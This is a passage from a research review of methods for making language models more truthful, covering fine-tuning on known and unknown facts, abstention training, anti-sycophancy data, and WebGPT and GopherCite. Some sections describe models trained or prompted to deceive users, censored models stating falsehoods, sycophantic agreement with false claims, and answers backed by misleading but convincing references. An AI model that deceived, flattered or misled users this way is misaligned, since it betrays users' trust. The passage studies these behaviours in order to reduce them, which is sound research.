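Their correction subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that endorse a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above its level in the reference model. In the illustration with weights of 1 and 1.5, it is half a point. They prove that the resulting policy stays as close as possible to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce, but they did not train a model with this method. The correction requires a reliable detector of agreement and prior knowledge that the user's belief is false.

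### From the best policy to a trained model

These results describe the policy that would score best, and training may stop well short of it. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and exact optimization, whereas in practice reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and training ends after a limited number of updates. Their test with repeated draws suggests that the direction of a change may hold despite these approximations, but the odds of 148 to 1 are not a forecast for any particular model.

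A benchmark acts as a training signal only to the extent that developers train towards it, and they also train on human preferences, safety data and their own internal tests. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala calls the work with Kalai "entirely theoretical". It shows that a model which maximises its score on such benchmarks will guess, but not what share of the false statements in current models comes from this incentive and what share from missing knowledge. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the same point about the work, and proposes separating the two causes by comparing how a model responds to questions about obscure but real things and to questions that have no answer. The model has almost equally little information in both cases, although the honest reply differs, so missing knowledge alone would poorly explain a difference in its responses.

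## Experiments with curated examples

Experimenters can test the imitation argument by comparing the effects of training a model on example answers that ignore what it knows and on answers matched to its knowledge. Most such tests use short factual questions, because experimenters can check the answers automatically and find out beforehand which questions the model gets right. The earliest experiments with curated examples had a broader aim and mattered mainly because they showed how little data is needed to change a model's behaviour.

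### Small datasets and a distilled prompt

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on 80 short texts, each a question on a sensitive topic with a carefully written answer. Human raters found that the tuned models kept closer to the intended values. The effect grew with model size, and scores on ordinary language tasks hardly changed. The study measured toxicity and agreement with a written set of positions, so it did not directly test truthfulness, but it showed that a few dozen examples can change how a large model answers questions that are not in the examples.

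Askell and colleagues at Anthropic went a step further the same year in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, and wrote no new answers at all for the training itself. They composed a long prompt of invented conversations in which an assistant is helpful, honest and harmless. They then trained the model to behave without the prompt as it had behaved with it. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the model in training, this "context distillation" minimises

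$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(x \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big).$$

The plain language models showed the trend that Lin and colleagues had found, with larger models doing worse on TruthfulQA. Distilling the prompt into the models removed this trend, with no noticeable alignment tax for the largest ones. A distilled prompt supplies almost no facts about the world, so the gain must have come from knowledge that the larger models already had but did not use when simply continuing text.

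### Facts the model knew and facts it did not

Testing the imitation argument directly requires knowing whether the model already had the fact in each training example. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on PaLM 2-S, the middle of the five sizes of Google's 2023 model PaLM 2. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata entries into questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation.

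They put each question to the model under ten different prompts, each with four random examples of the same type of question. Under each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions as follows:

| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | most probable answer right under all ten prompts | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
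| Maybe known | right under some of the ten | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | never right, but at least one random sample is | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | none of the 170 answers right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

The sorting held up well. After fine-tuning, no model got more than 3.2% of the "unknown" test questions right.

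Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned models on training sets of 6,142 examples that differed only in their share of facts unknown to the model. The test questions were about other people and places, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. Each model was trained for up to 50 passes through the data, by which point it reproduced every training answer.

The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when a model had picked up most of the known examples and few of the unknown. At that point the unknown examples did no harm, and removing them changed almost nothing. The damage came later, as the model went on to memorise them. A simple regression describes it well ($R^2 = 0.86$). With $k$ and $u$ for the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training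 set,

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown examples should therefore lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. It actually fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The most extreme training set contained only unknown facts. After 50 passes, accuracy on test questions from the "highly known" category had fallen to 55.8%, from 95.6% at the early peak. Accuracy also fell on seven types of question absent from training. For example, training on the locations of obscure places made the model worse at naming the founder of an organisation.

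Gekhman and colleagues found that training on "maybe known" facts gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for "highly known" ones, although they had expected the best-known facts to make the best training examples. Nearly all of the difference came from test questions that the model answered inconsistently. Training a model to give the right answer when several compete seems to help more than training it to give an answer it already gives reliably.

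This supports the imitation argument less clearly than the paper's title suggests. Gao and Schulman were concerned with questions the model cannot answer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues measured the loss of answers it could have given. Because all of these models answered every question, the experiment could not have detected a greater willingness to guess. Gekhman and colleagues also count an error as a hallucination whether the model has lost the fact or still holds it and writes something else. They think the model learned to produce answers that aren't grounded in its knowledge, which fits the spread of errors to unrelated questions. A competing explanation comes from work by Sun and colleagues, described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. If that is the main mechanism,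 the model is using particular names where they don't belong, and the errors can be explained without a general habit of guessing.

The habit itself shows up more plainly in an experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Suppose a model has no useful associations for a group of training questions. It can still reduce its loss on them by learning one distribution of answers to use for all of them, the best blind guess:

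$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the target answer to question $i$. Under SFT, the blind guess simply reproduces how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this distribution whenever a test question was unfamiliar.

One experiment fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. In one training set, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly across all four letters. The tuned model chose the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C, whatever the right answer was.

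Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and varied which training questions were answered "I don't know". They measured how unfamiliar each question was to the pretrained model by sampling 12 answers from it and counting the wrong ones. A model trained on the true answer to every question gave more false answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but to questions chosen without regard to familiarity, and it abstained at about the same rate however familiar the question was.

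That third model is the most informative part of the experiment because it rules out the explanation that any large number of "I don't know" examples makes a model cautious. The phrase has to be paired with questions that this particular model can't answer. The result supports the imitation argument, but it comes from a single small model from 2023. Kang and colleagues also leave open what happens with partly familiar questions, which are probably most of what people ask.

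Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar relabelling on their half-unknown training set, and their figures show what it costs. They report accuracy only on the questions the model attempted. Converted to shares of all test questions, the results are:

| Target for unknown examples | Stage | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true answer | early peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | early peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
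| true answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the early peak, relabelling removed about 35 wrong answers and about 7 right ones per hundred questions. Almost any user would be better off with that change, even though accuracy would fall from 43.0% to 36.3% under right-or-wrong grading. The relabelled model's accuracy on attempted questions also stayed at 61.8% through the long training that damaged the model trained without relabelling.

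According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta applied the main lesson to its Llama 3 models by selecting instruction examples to agree with what the models had learned in pretraining.

### Teaching a model to mark its ignorance

Two methods from late 2023 use this to create training data. They differ in how they determine what a model knows and in what they train it to write when it does not know the answer.

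In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ask the pretrained model every question in a training set once. They put a question in a "certain" set if the model's answer matches the reference answer, and in an "uncertain" set otherwise. In both sets, they keep the reference answer and add the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" after it, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set. They then train the model on this data with one pass of ordinary SFT. In use, the model answers first and is then asked the same question about its certainty.

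They also tried a version that needs no reference answers for the sorting. The model answers each question ten times, and the spread of the answers gives an entropy,

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the ten that gave answer $j$. Ten identical answers give 0, an even split between two gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get the "unsure" label. This usually worked as well as the comparison with reference answers or better. It has an obvious weak point with imitative falsehoods: a model that repeats the same misconception ten times has an entropy of 0, so the method would train it to say that it is sure.

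Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and on MMLU. Their main measure, average precision, is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary SFT in 10 of 12 comparisons. The gains were mostly slight for the smaller models, but the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 51.9 to 68.9 on MMLU subjects it had trained on and from 67.4 to 77.4 on those it had not.

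On three sets of questions that have no answer because they rest on a false premise or an invented concept, the tuned 13-billion-parameter model declined to answer 96 to 98% of the time. After ordinary SFT, the same model declined only 2 to 12% of the time, even though the prompt allowed it to. Before any fine-tuning, it declined 5 to 28% of the time, so SFT on complete answers made this model less likely to decline, as expected from the imitation argument. The 3-billion model showed the same pattern, but the 7-billion model declined more often after ordinary SFT than before any fine-tuning.

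A model that declined everything would score 100% on questions without answers, so these figures need to be reported with an over-refusal rate. R-Tuning's two main measures do not provide one. Accuracy on the questions a model chose to answer leaves out those it wrongly declined, and average precision measures how answers are ranked, not when the model declines to answer. R-Tuning also risks harm by keeping the true answer in the training data for "uncertain" questions. This still teaches the model to write facts it does not know, which Gekhman and colleagues later found harmful in long training. A single pass over the data probably limits the harm.

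Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured over-refusal directly. They started with 8,000 TriviaQA questions and Llama 2 Chat 13B, which Meta had already trained with human feedback. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that were right as the model's expected accuracy. The simplest version of the method counted a question as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. They then trained the model to answer known questions with one of its own right answers, and unknown questions with a fixed apology saying that it could not provide an answer.

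Two refinements use more of the information in the ten samples. The first begins the target response to each known question with a statement of confidence, in numbers or words, that matches the expected accuracy. The second, called Multisample, uses all ten samples as training examples but replaces the wrong ones with the apology. If nine of the ten were right, the training data contains nine answers and one apology for that question.

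Yang and colleagues compared each tuned model with the original, question by question. Their prudence score covers the questions that neither model answers correctly and gives the share on which the tuned model abstains. Their "over-conservativeness" score is an over-refusal rate: the share of questions the original answered correctly on which the tuned model abstains. These are the results on TriviaQA:

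| Method | Prudence | Over-refusal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| SFT on the true answers | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| prompt that permits abstaining, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| simple known/unknown labels | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The two scores have different denominators, so the trade-off is easier to see per hundred questions. The original model got 74 right and 26 wrong. The prompt turned 9 of the right answers and at most 9 of the wrong ones into abstentions, so it gained nothing on balance. Training with verbal confidence removed 8 right answers and up to 15 wrong ones, and Multisample removed 12 right answers and up to 18 wrong ones. The number of right answers lost may be slightly lower, since a few replies contained both an apology and the right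 answer, and the accuracy column counts those as correct.

Over-refusal grew on questions from a different source. On a set of unambiguous questions that people had typed into Google, Multisample declined 24% of those that the original model could answer, and the version with verbal confidence declined 14%. Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known. Training on labels that distinguish degrees of knowledge clearly worked better here than training on labels with a single cut-off. Multisample abstained on 86% of the questions, the version with verbal confidence on 80%, and the version with simple labels on only 34%.

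The comparison model, trained on the true answers to the same 8,000 questions, provides separate evidence about the effect of training on unknown facts. About a quarter of those answers were ones the model could hardly have known. On 1,000 questions that the original model had written and answered correctly, the comparison model scored 87.7%, while the models trained with honest labels stayed near 96%. Those models were only slightly less helpful in general. GPT-4 graded replies to everyday requests on a scale of 1 to 10, giving the original model 8.62, the verbal confidence model 8.61 and the Multisample model 8.56.

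The word "honesty" in the title depends on an assumption that Yang and colleagues state openly. They cannot see what the model represents as true, so they treat a wrong answer as a sign that it does not know. They think this is reasonable for general trivia, where the model is more likely to have made up a wrong answer than to have learned a misconception, and they avoided TruthfulQA-style questions for that reason. If the model has absorbed a popular falsehood, their labels would teach it to say it does not know something that it represents as true, which would make it more truthful but, in the strict sense, less honest.

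Later researchers have kept model-specific labels but changed the training method or the type of system trained. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) cites Yang and colleagues' finding that full fine-tuning for honesty can hurt question answering, and so trains only a small add-on that outputs a confidence score alongside the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that answer using retrieved documents. Whether such a system "knows" an answer depends on the documents as well as the model, so the training labels must account for both.

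### Synthetic examples against sycophancy

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google used generated examples to reduce sycophancy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They had found that their PaLM models rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but often accepted them when the user claimed to agree with them.

To reduce models' tendency to agree with users, one experiment used a program to generate training examples from existing public datasets. Each example pairs a claim known to be true or false, such as that a given sentence has a positive tone, with an invented user who agrees or disagrees with it. The program sets the user's opinion at random, and the target answer depends only on whether the claim is true, so a model that relies on the opinion will do worse in training.

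One preparation step resembles the experiments on known and unknown facts. Before training, the researchers asked each model about the claims without the user's opinion, and discarded examples whose claims the model could not judge. A model cannot learn to put truth before the user's opinion if it cannot tell whether the claim is true.

After a short round of fine-tuning, the models repeated the user's view less often on questions of opinion, by up to about ten percentage points. All but the smallest model also kept rejecting false sums that the user endorsed. Scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. However, the training and test prompts were similar, since in both a user states a view and asks for agreement. Success on these prompts does not guarantee success when a user challenges a correct answer three turns into a conversation.

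### Training on honest answers

Filtered facts and calibrated labels help when a model lacks knowledge, but not when it has learned to conceal or distort something it knows. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic studied such deception in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), using models that they and others had deliberately trained or prompted to deceive. They found that simple methods worked best, including fine-tuning on honest responses given despite instructions to deceive.

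The data take two forms, both with a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that tells the assistant to mislead people. One prompt tells it to act as a car mechanic who plays down grinding brakes and warning lights. In the "goals" data, the user asks whether the assistant has deceptive aims, and the target reply discloses them. In the "follow-up" data, the assistant has already misled the user, who asks whether the last answer was honest, and the target reply admits that it was not. The model is trained only on the honest replies.

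A model that experimenters have trained to lie may be easier to correct than one whose dishonesty arose in ordinary development. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied a more natural case, open models from Chinese developers that are trained to avoid or distort politically sensitive subjects. The Qwen3 models often state falsehoods when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the relevant knowledge.

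For the test, the researchers kept 90 questions on which Qwen3-32B had done especially badly, along with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. GPT-4.1-mini generated the facts, a second model verified them, and Gemini 3 Flash judged which ones each answer mentioned or contradicted. The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters, on up to 5,000 examples from each of several datasets, none of which covered the sensitive subjects.

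Honesty training improved both models. Given ten attempts per question, the original 8-billion-parameter model produced 26% of the facts, and the tuned one produced 73%. The tuned model could not have learned these facts from the training examples, so they must already have been in the original model. Every method tested, including this one, left some false answers.

Casademunt and colleagues generally got better results when they had the Qwen models rewrite the replies in Anthropic's two datasets, which Claude had written. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. Yang and colleagues had also used their model's own correct answers as targets. The rewriting also answers the objection that the tuned models were merely copying a less censored Western model.

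The best dataset overall was a follow-up set adapted from work by Dietz and colleagues, also with replies from Qwen3-32B. In it, the assistant's first answer is sometimes deceptive and sometimes honest, and in the target reply the assistant says which it was. A model cannot do well on such data by confessing every time. That may be why this dataset performed best, but no experiment tested the effect of this feature alone, and the choice of dataset was based on a development set of just ten questions.

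Fine-tuning on the control dataset, Alpaca, also made the models more truthful on the censored subjects, even though Alpaca is a standard collection of instructions and answers with no special connection to honesty. The benefit disappeared when Casademunt and colleagues replaced Alpaca's answers with ones from DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model. Part of the apparent gain in honesty may therefore come from weakening earlier censorship training, or from the models adopting the attitudes of whichever model wrote the answers. Honesty data still improved truthfulness more than Alpaca did, so some of the gain came from its content.

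### Truthfulness or a style of answering

The Alpaca result raises the question of what the models in all of these experiments learned when their answers improved. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches only a style or format. They had obtained a competitive assistant, LIMA, by fine-tuning on just 1,000 good examples. Gekhman and colleagues think this view goes too far. Their training sets all had the same format and differed only in which facts they contained, yet the choice of facts changed how well the models used their existing knowledge, so fine-tuning affected more than style.

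It is harder to establish whether a model that learns to say "I don't know" is drawing on its own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues gave the "certain" and "uncertain" questions to a different model, GPT-3.5, and measured how much its answers varied. In 13 of 15 comparisons, they varied more on the questions that the smaller model had missed. The "uncertain" questions were thus harder for language models in general, and a model could learn to hedge on anything that sounds obscure without any access to what it knows. Recognising hard questions and recognising gaps in its own knowledge would lead a model to the same response on most test questions. The responses would differ when a question sounds easy but the model lacks the fact, or sounds obscure but the model has it. Training a model on labels made for another model with different knowledge could test which ability it learns. If these labels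 worked just as well as its own, the model would have learned only to recognise hard questions.

Casademunt and colleagues found some evidence that a model can contain the correct information even when its answers are false. They showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The censored models judged this nearly as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini. Honesty training improved this ability slightly in the smaller model and not at all in the larger. The training seems to have mainly changed what the models would write, as one would hope, but it doesn't prevent errors when a model has learned false information as fact.

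The risk of mistaking style for truth is greatest when training and test questions come from the same benchmark. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) tried to restore truthfulness in small models trained to imitate larger ones. They trained models of up to 1.2 billion parameters on 80% of TruthfulQA and tested them on the rest. The training data paired true and false answers, for example that fortune cookies originated in San Francisco (true) or in China (false), so the method is closer to preference training than to plain SFT. A penalty kept the repaired model close to the original.

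Shubham and colleagues' score compares the odds of the true and false answers, and lower is better. It improved by 1.6 to 6.1%, while the models' ability to predict ordinary text changed by less than 1%. In the largest model, the score fell from 5.25 to 4.93, a small change. Even a large change would have been hard to interpret, because a model trained on four fifths of TruthfulQA can learn the known shortcuts in its answer options. The researchers did not ask the models to write their own answers, so they did not test whether users would get more truthful answers.

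Nearly all of the evidence also concerns answers of a few words, where "I don't know" can replace the whole reply. When a model writes a biography, it may know only half of the details, so the training example should include those and omit the rest. Kang and colleagues point out that such examples take a lot of work to write, since each has to fit what one model knows. Training with a reward avoids this problem because the model writes the text, and a person or program only has to judge it.

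## Experiments with human judgments of truth

Judging a long answer is easier than writing one that fits a model's knowledge, but the judge still has to check whether it is true. Checking a paragraph on an unfamiliar subject may take several searches, and two people who search separately may reach different verdicts. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to make checking easier by having the model supply evidence with its answer. Other projects at the time did not give raters this help.

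The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the results are still useful because some show how much human labels add to web search or demonstrations, which is hard to tell from a finished product. Evans and colleagues proposed that people judge whether each statement is true, but none of the experiments quite did this. Raters mostly chose the better of two answers, and truth was one of several considerations.

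### Evidence for the rater

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives the question, the text of the current page and a summary of its past actions. It replies with a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The system stores each quoted passage as a reference, with the page's title and domain. When the model stops browsing, it writes a paragraph-length answer from the question and the stored passages.

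Nearly all the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors first answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser, and the model learned by SFT to imitate their commands and answers. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, most of them written by models. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each answer's sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and then chose the better answer overall. In nine out of ten comparisons, most of these steps were optional, and training used only the final choice.

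Raters had the references in front of them, so they did not have to do any research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Nakano and colleagues told raters to look first for unsupported information, and to give it more weight than whether the answer addressed the question. Each comparison still took about ten minutes, and each demonstration about fifteen, for a total of roughly 5,100 hours of work across the whole dataset.

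Nakano and colleagues trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They used it for reinforcement learning and for a simpler method called best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Best-of-$n$ needs no further training of the language model, but it multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

DeepMind's GopherCite gives the rater less to read. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. They built it on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search rather than browsing, reads the pages that come back, and writes an answer followed by one quotation from one of them. A constraint on the output ensures that the quotation matches the source word for word.

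Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They were told to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. They then chose between two answers. Menick and colleagues kept only raters who matched the researchers' own choices at least 85% of the time on a test set, and collected about 33,000 rated pairs from them. The researchers prompted Gopher to write tens of thousands of candidate answers instead of paying people to write demonstrations, and trained on about 5,000 that contractors had approved.

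### What the labels added to search

A model that can look things up should make fewer factual errors than one that can't, whatever its raters prefer. To credit the labels, one has to compare systems that search in the same way. Menick and colleagues did this on two small sets of questions, 115 from Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) and 121 from ELI5. The figures give the share of answers that raters found both plausible and supported:

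| Training and selection | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on approved answers, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| reinforcement learning, best of 64 (ELI5: best of 16) | 74.8% | 66.9% |

For comparison, the reference answers and passages that come with Natural Questions scored 83.5%. The margins of error are 6 to 8 points, so the ten-point gains from reinforcement learning are probably real. The gains from choosing among 64 answers, 30 points on one set and 22 on the other, are much too large to be due to chance. They come entirely from the reward model, because a randomly picked answer would be no better on average than the first.

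The first row of the table already reflects human judgment, since raters had approved the examples used for SFT. On ELI5, SFT seems to have contributed little. Menick and colleagues also tested Gopher with search results and a prompt but no fine-tuning, using a text-matching program to find a quotation for each answer. This version scored 42.1%, slightly more than the SFT model's first answers.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ use the same reward model, yet combining them improved results on one question set and worsened them on the other. Menick and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, which leaves best-of-$n$ with less variety to choose from. They also used a larger share of ELI5 questions during reinforcement learning.

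The WebGPT experiments gave a similar ranking. With the largest GPT-3, raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone won 58% of such comparisons, and adding it to best-of-64 helped little. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the reward score by only about 0.13 points, enough to win 53% of comparisons against the model trained on half as many.

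Raters also preferred the best WebGPT model's answers 56% of the time over those of the contractors it had learned from, and 69% of the time over the top-voted Reddit answers. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues removed the references and hired new raters. They argue that human feedback was essential to beating the contractors, because they would not expect a model that only imitated them to win more than half the time. They concede that such a model might do so if it made fewer mistakes than the people it imitated.

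Those wins are for overall usefulness, though. The preference labels helped the model write answers that raters preferred to those of the contractors it had learned from, but the two sets of answers were about equally factually accurate. GopherCite's best answers won only 43% of comparisons with Reddit answers, but that figure isn't comparable to WebGPT's 69%, because Menick and colleagues kept only Reddit answers that linked to a source, which tend to be better than average.

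In a side experiment with WebGPT, search raised accuracy on short factual questions by 11 to 13 percentage points without any preference labels. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 questions from TriviaQA, and it answered 58.7% of the test questions correctly. When they also gave it the output of the imitation-trained browsing model, it answered 69.5% correctly. On questions that did not overlap with the training data, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 52.4%.

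### Why a supported answer can be false

WebGPT's best model answered 75% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, and 54% both truthfully and informatively. The largest GPT-3 had reached 58% and 21% with the cautious prompt, mostly by replacing falsehoods with non-answers. WebGPT gave fewer falsehoods and fewer non-answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you.

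The comparison between WebGPT and GPT-3 is imperfect. Because TruthfulQA is meant for short answers, Nakano and colleagues cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) and dropped any unfinished sentence at the end. This may have removed false claims that came late in an answer, or corrections that followed a myth. It also left about 3% of the answers empty, and these counted as true but uninformative. People judged WebGPT's answers, while an automated scorer judged GPT-3's. This difference probably matters little, since the scorer agrees closely with human judgments of GPT-3's answers, and GPT-3's scores of 58% and 21% come from human judges. Cutting the answers is also unlikely to explain a 33-point gap in true and informative answers.

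However, the effects of search and labels can't be separated in this result, because every WebGPT model tested used both browsing and best-of-$n$. Nakano and colleagues attribute the drop in imitative falsehoods to a preference for reliable sources, which they think came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from their own instructions to use trustworthy references. The preference was far from dependable. When asked whether a wish will succeed if you dream of doing something, the model replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

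GopherCite did much worse on the same benchmark:

| Model | Plausible and supported | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, prompted, no search | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite, SFT, best of 16 | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Raters accepted 59% of GopherCite's answers as plausible and supported, but only 22% were true by TruthfulQA's standard. For example, GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. It also said that firemen burn houses that contain controversial books, quoting a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters marked these claims as supported because the quotations contained them, although their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true.

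Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem in requiring answers to be supported by quotations, because some true answers have no source to quote. Hardly anyone publishes a page stating that Red Bull does not make wings grow. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because articles debunk it. Claims that something does not exist or never happened are generally hard to support. Showing with quotations that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require listing every president's occupation.

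Several differences between the two systems could explain why WebGPT did so much better. WebGPT's raters considered whether a source was trustworthy and could accept common knowledge without a reference, while GopherCite accepted any source Google returned and needed a quotation for everything. WebGPT also wrote its own search queries and could combine several passages. But the underlying models, the raters and the length of the answers differed as well, and no experiment varied these one at a time. The GopherCite results show that raters can approve of a quotation even when the answer isn't true, and that training a model on their approval may not make it more truthful.

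Nakano and colleagues recognised a related weakness in their own method, which rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In a small test, they asked about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, phrasing the question about each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. One affirming question asked why the government faked the moon landing. The model answered affirming questions inaccurately more often than the others, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion. References can also make the remaining errors more harmful, because they make an answer look more authoritative. As a remedy, both groups suggested debate, in which a model also has to look for evidence against a claim.

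### Declining to answer

Menick and colleagues also used GopherCite's reward model to determine when the system should decline to answer. They set a minimum score, and the system replied "I don't know" whenever its best answer scored lower. With a threshold that led the system to attempt about 70% of the questions, the share of attempted questions that received good answers rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5.

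The trade-off looks different per hundred questions:

| Question set | Policy | Good answers | Bad answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | answer everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions | answer about 70% | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5 | answer everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5 | answer about 70% | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, declining removed about 13 bad answers and about 17 good ones. On ELI5, it removed about 19 bad answers and 11 good ones. The trade-off is therefore better on questions that are harder for the system. Whether declining is worthwhile on easier questions depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. On Natural Questions, the attempted answers scored higher than the reference answers, which scored 83.5%, but the reference answers cover every question, and nobody tested people who were free to decline.

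This filter is applied after the language model, which still produces an answer to every question, so the developer can change the threshold without retraining. Menick and colleagues also found that the reward model's score was a better guide to when to decline than the probability the language model assigned to its answer. The score, learned from human judgments, thus reflected something about quality that this probability did not, at least for answers accompanied by a quotation.

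### Judging without references

The raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model, compared answers to all kinds of requests, usually without sources to check them against. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told the raters to put helpfulness to the user before truthfulness and harmlessness, because the researchers had not worked out how to train a model to refuse some requests without making it refuse harmless ones. For the final evaluation they reversed the order, since they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned from choices made under a different priority from the one raters used to judge the final model.

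Even in the final evaluation, raters could prefer the less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Ouyang and colleagues did ask that answers firmly correct false premises. If a question wrongly assumed that a politician had gone to jail, the answer should correct the mistake rather than just call the matter unclear.

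InstructGPT improved most clearly on closed tasks, such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information from the input. It invented information in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters have the source text for such tasks, much as WebGPT's raters had references, so it makes sense that human feedback would work well there. However, this GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned, so the gain comes from demonstrations and preference training together.

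On TruthfulQA, the size of the gain depends on who judges it. The automated scorer gave these results for the largest models with the default question-and-answer prompt:

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| after SFT on demonstrations | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| after SFT and reinforcement learning | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| the same, with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

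None of these models could search, so the table should show what preference labels add to demonstrations. At face value, the labels account for nearly all of the gain in answers that are both true and informative. SFT raised the truth score by 23 points but the share of true and informative answers by only 2, while reinforcement learning raised that share by 48.

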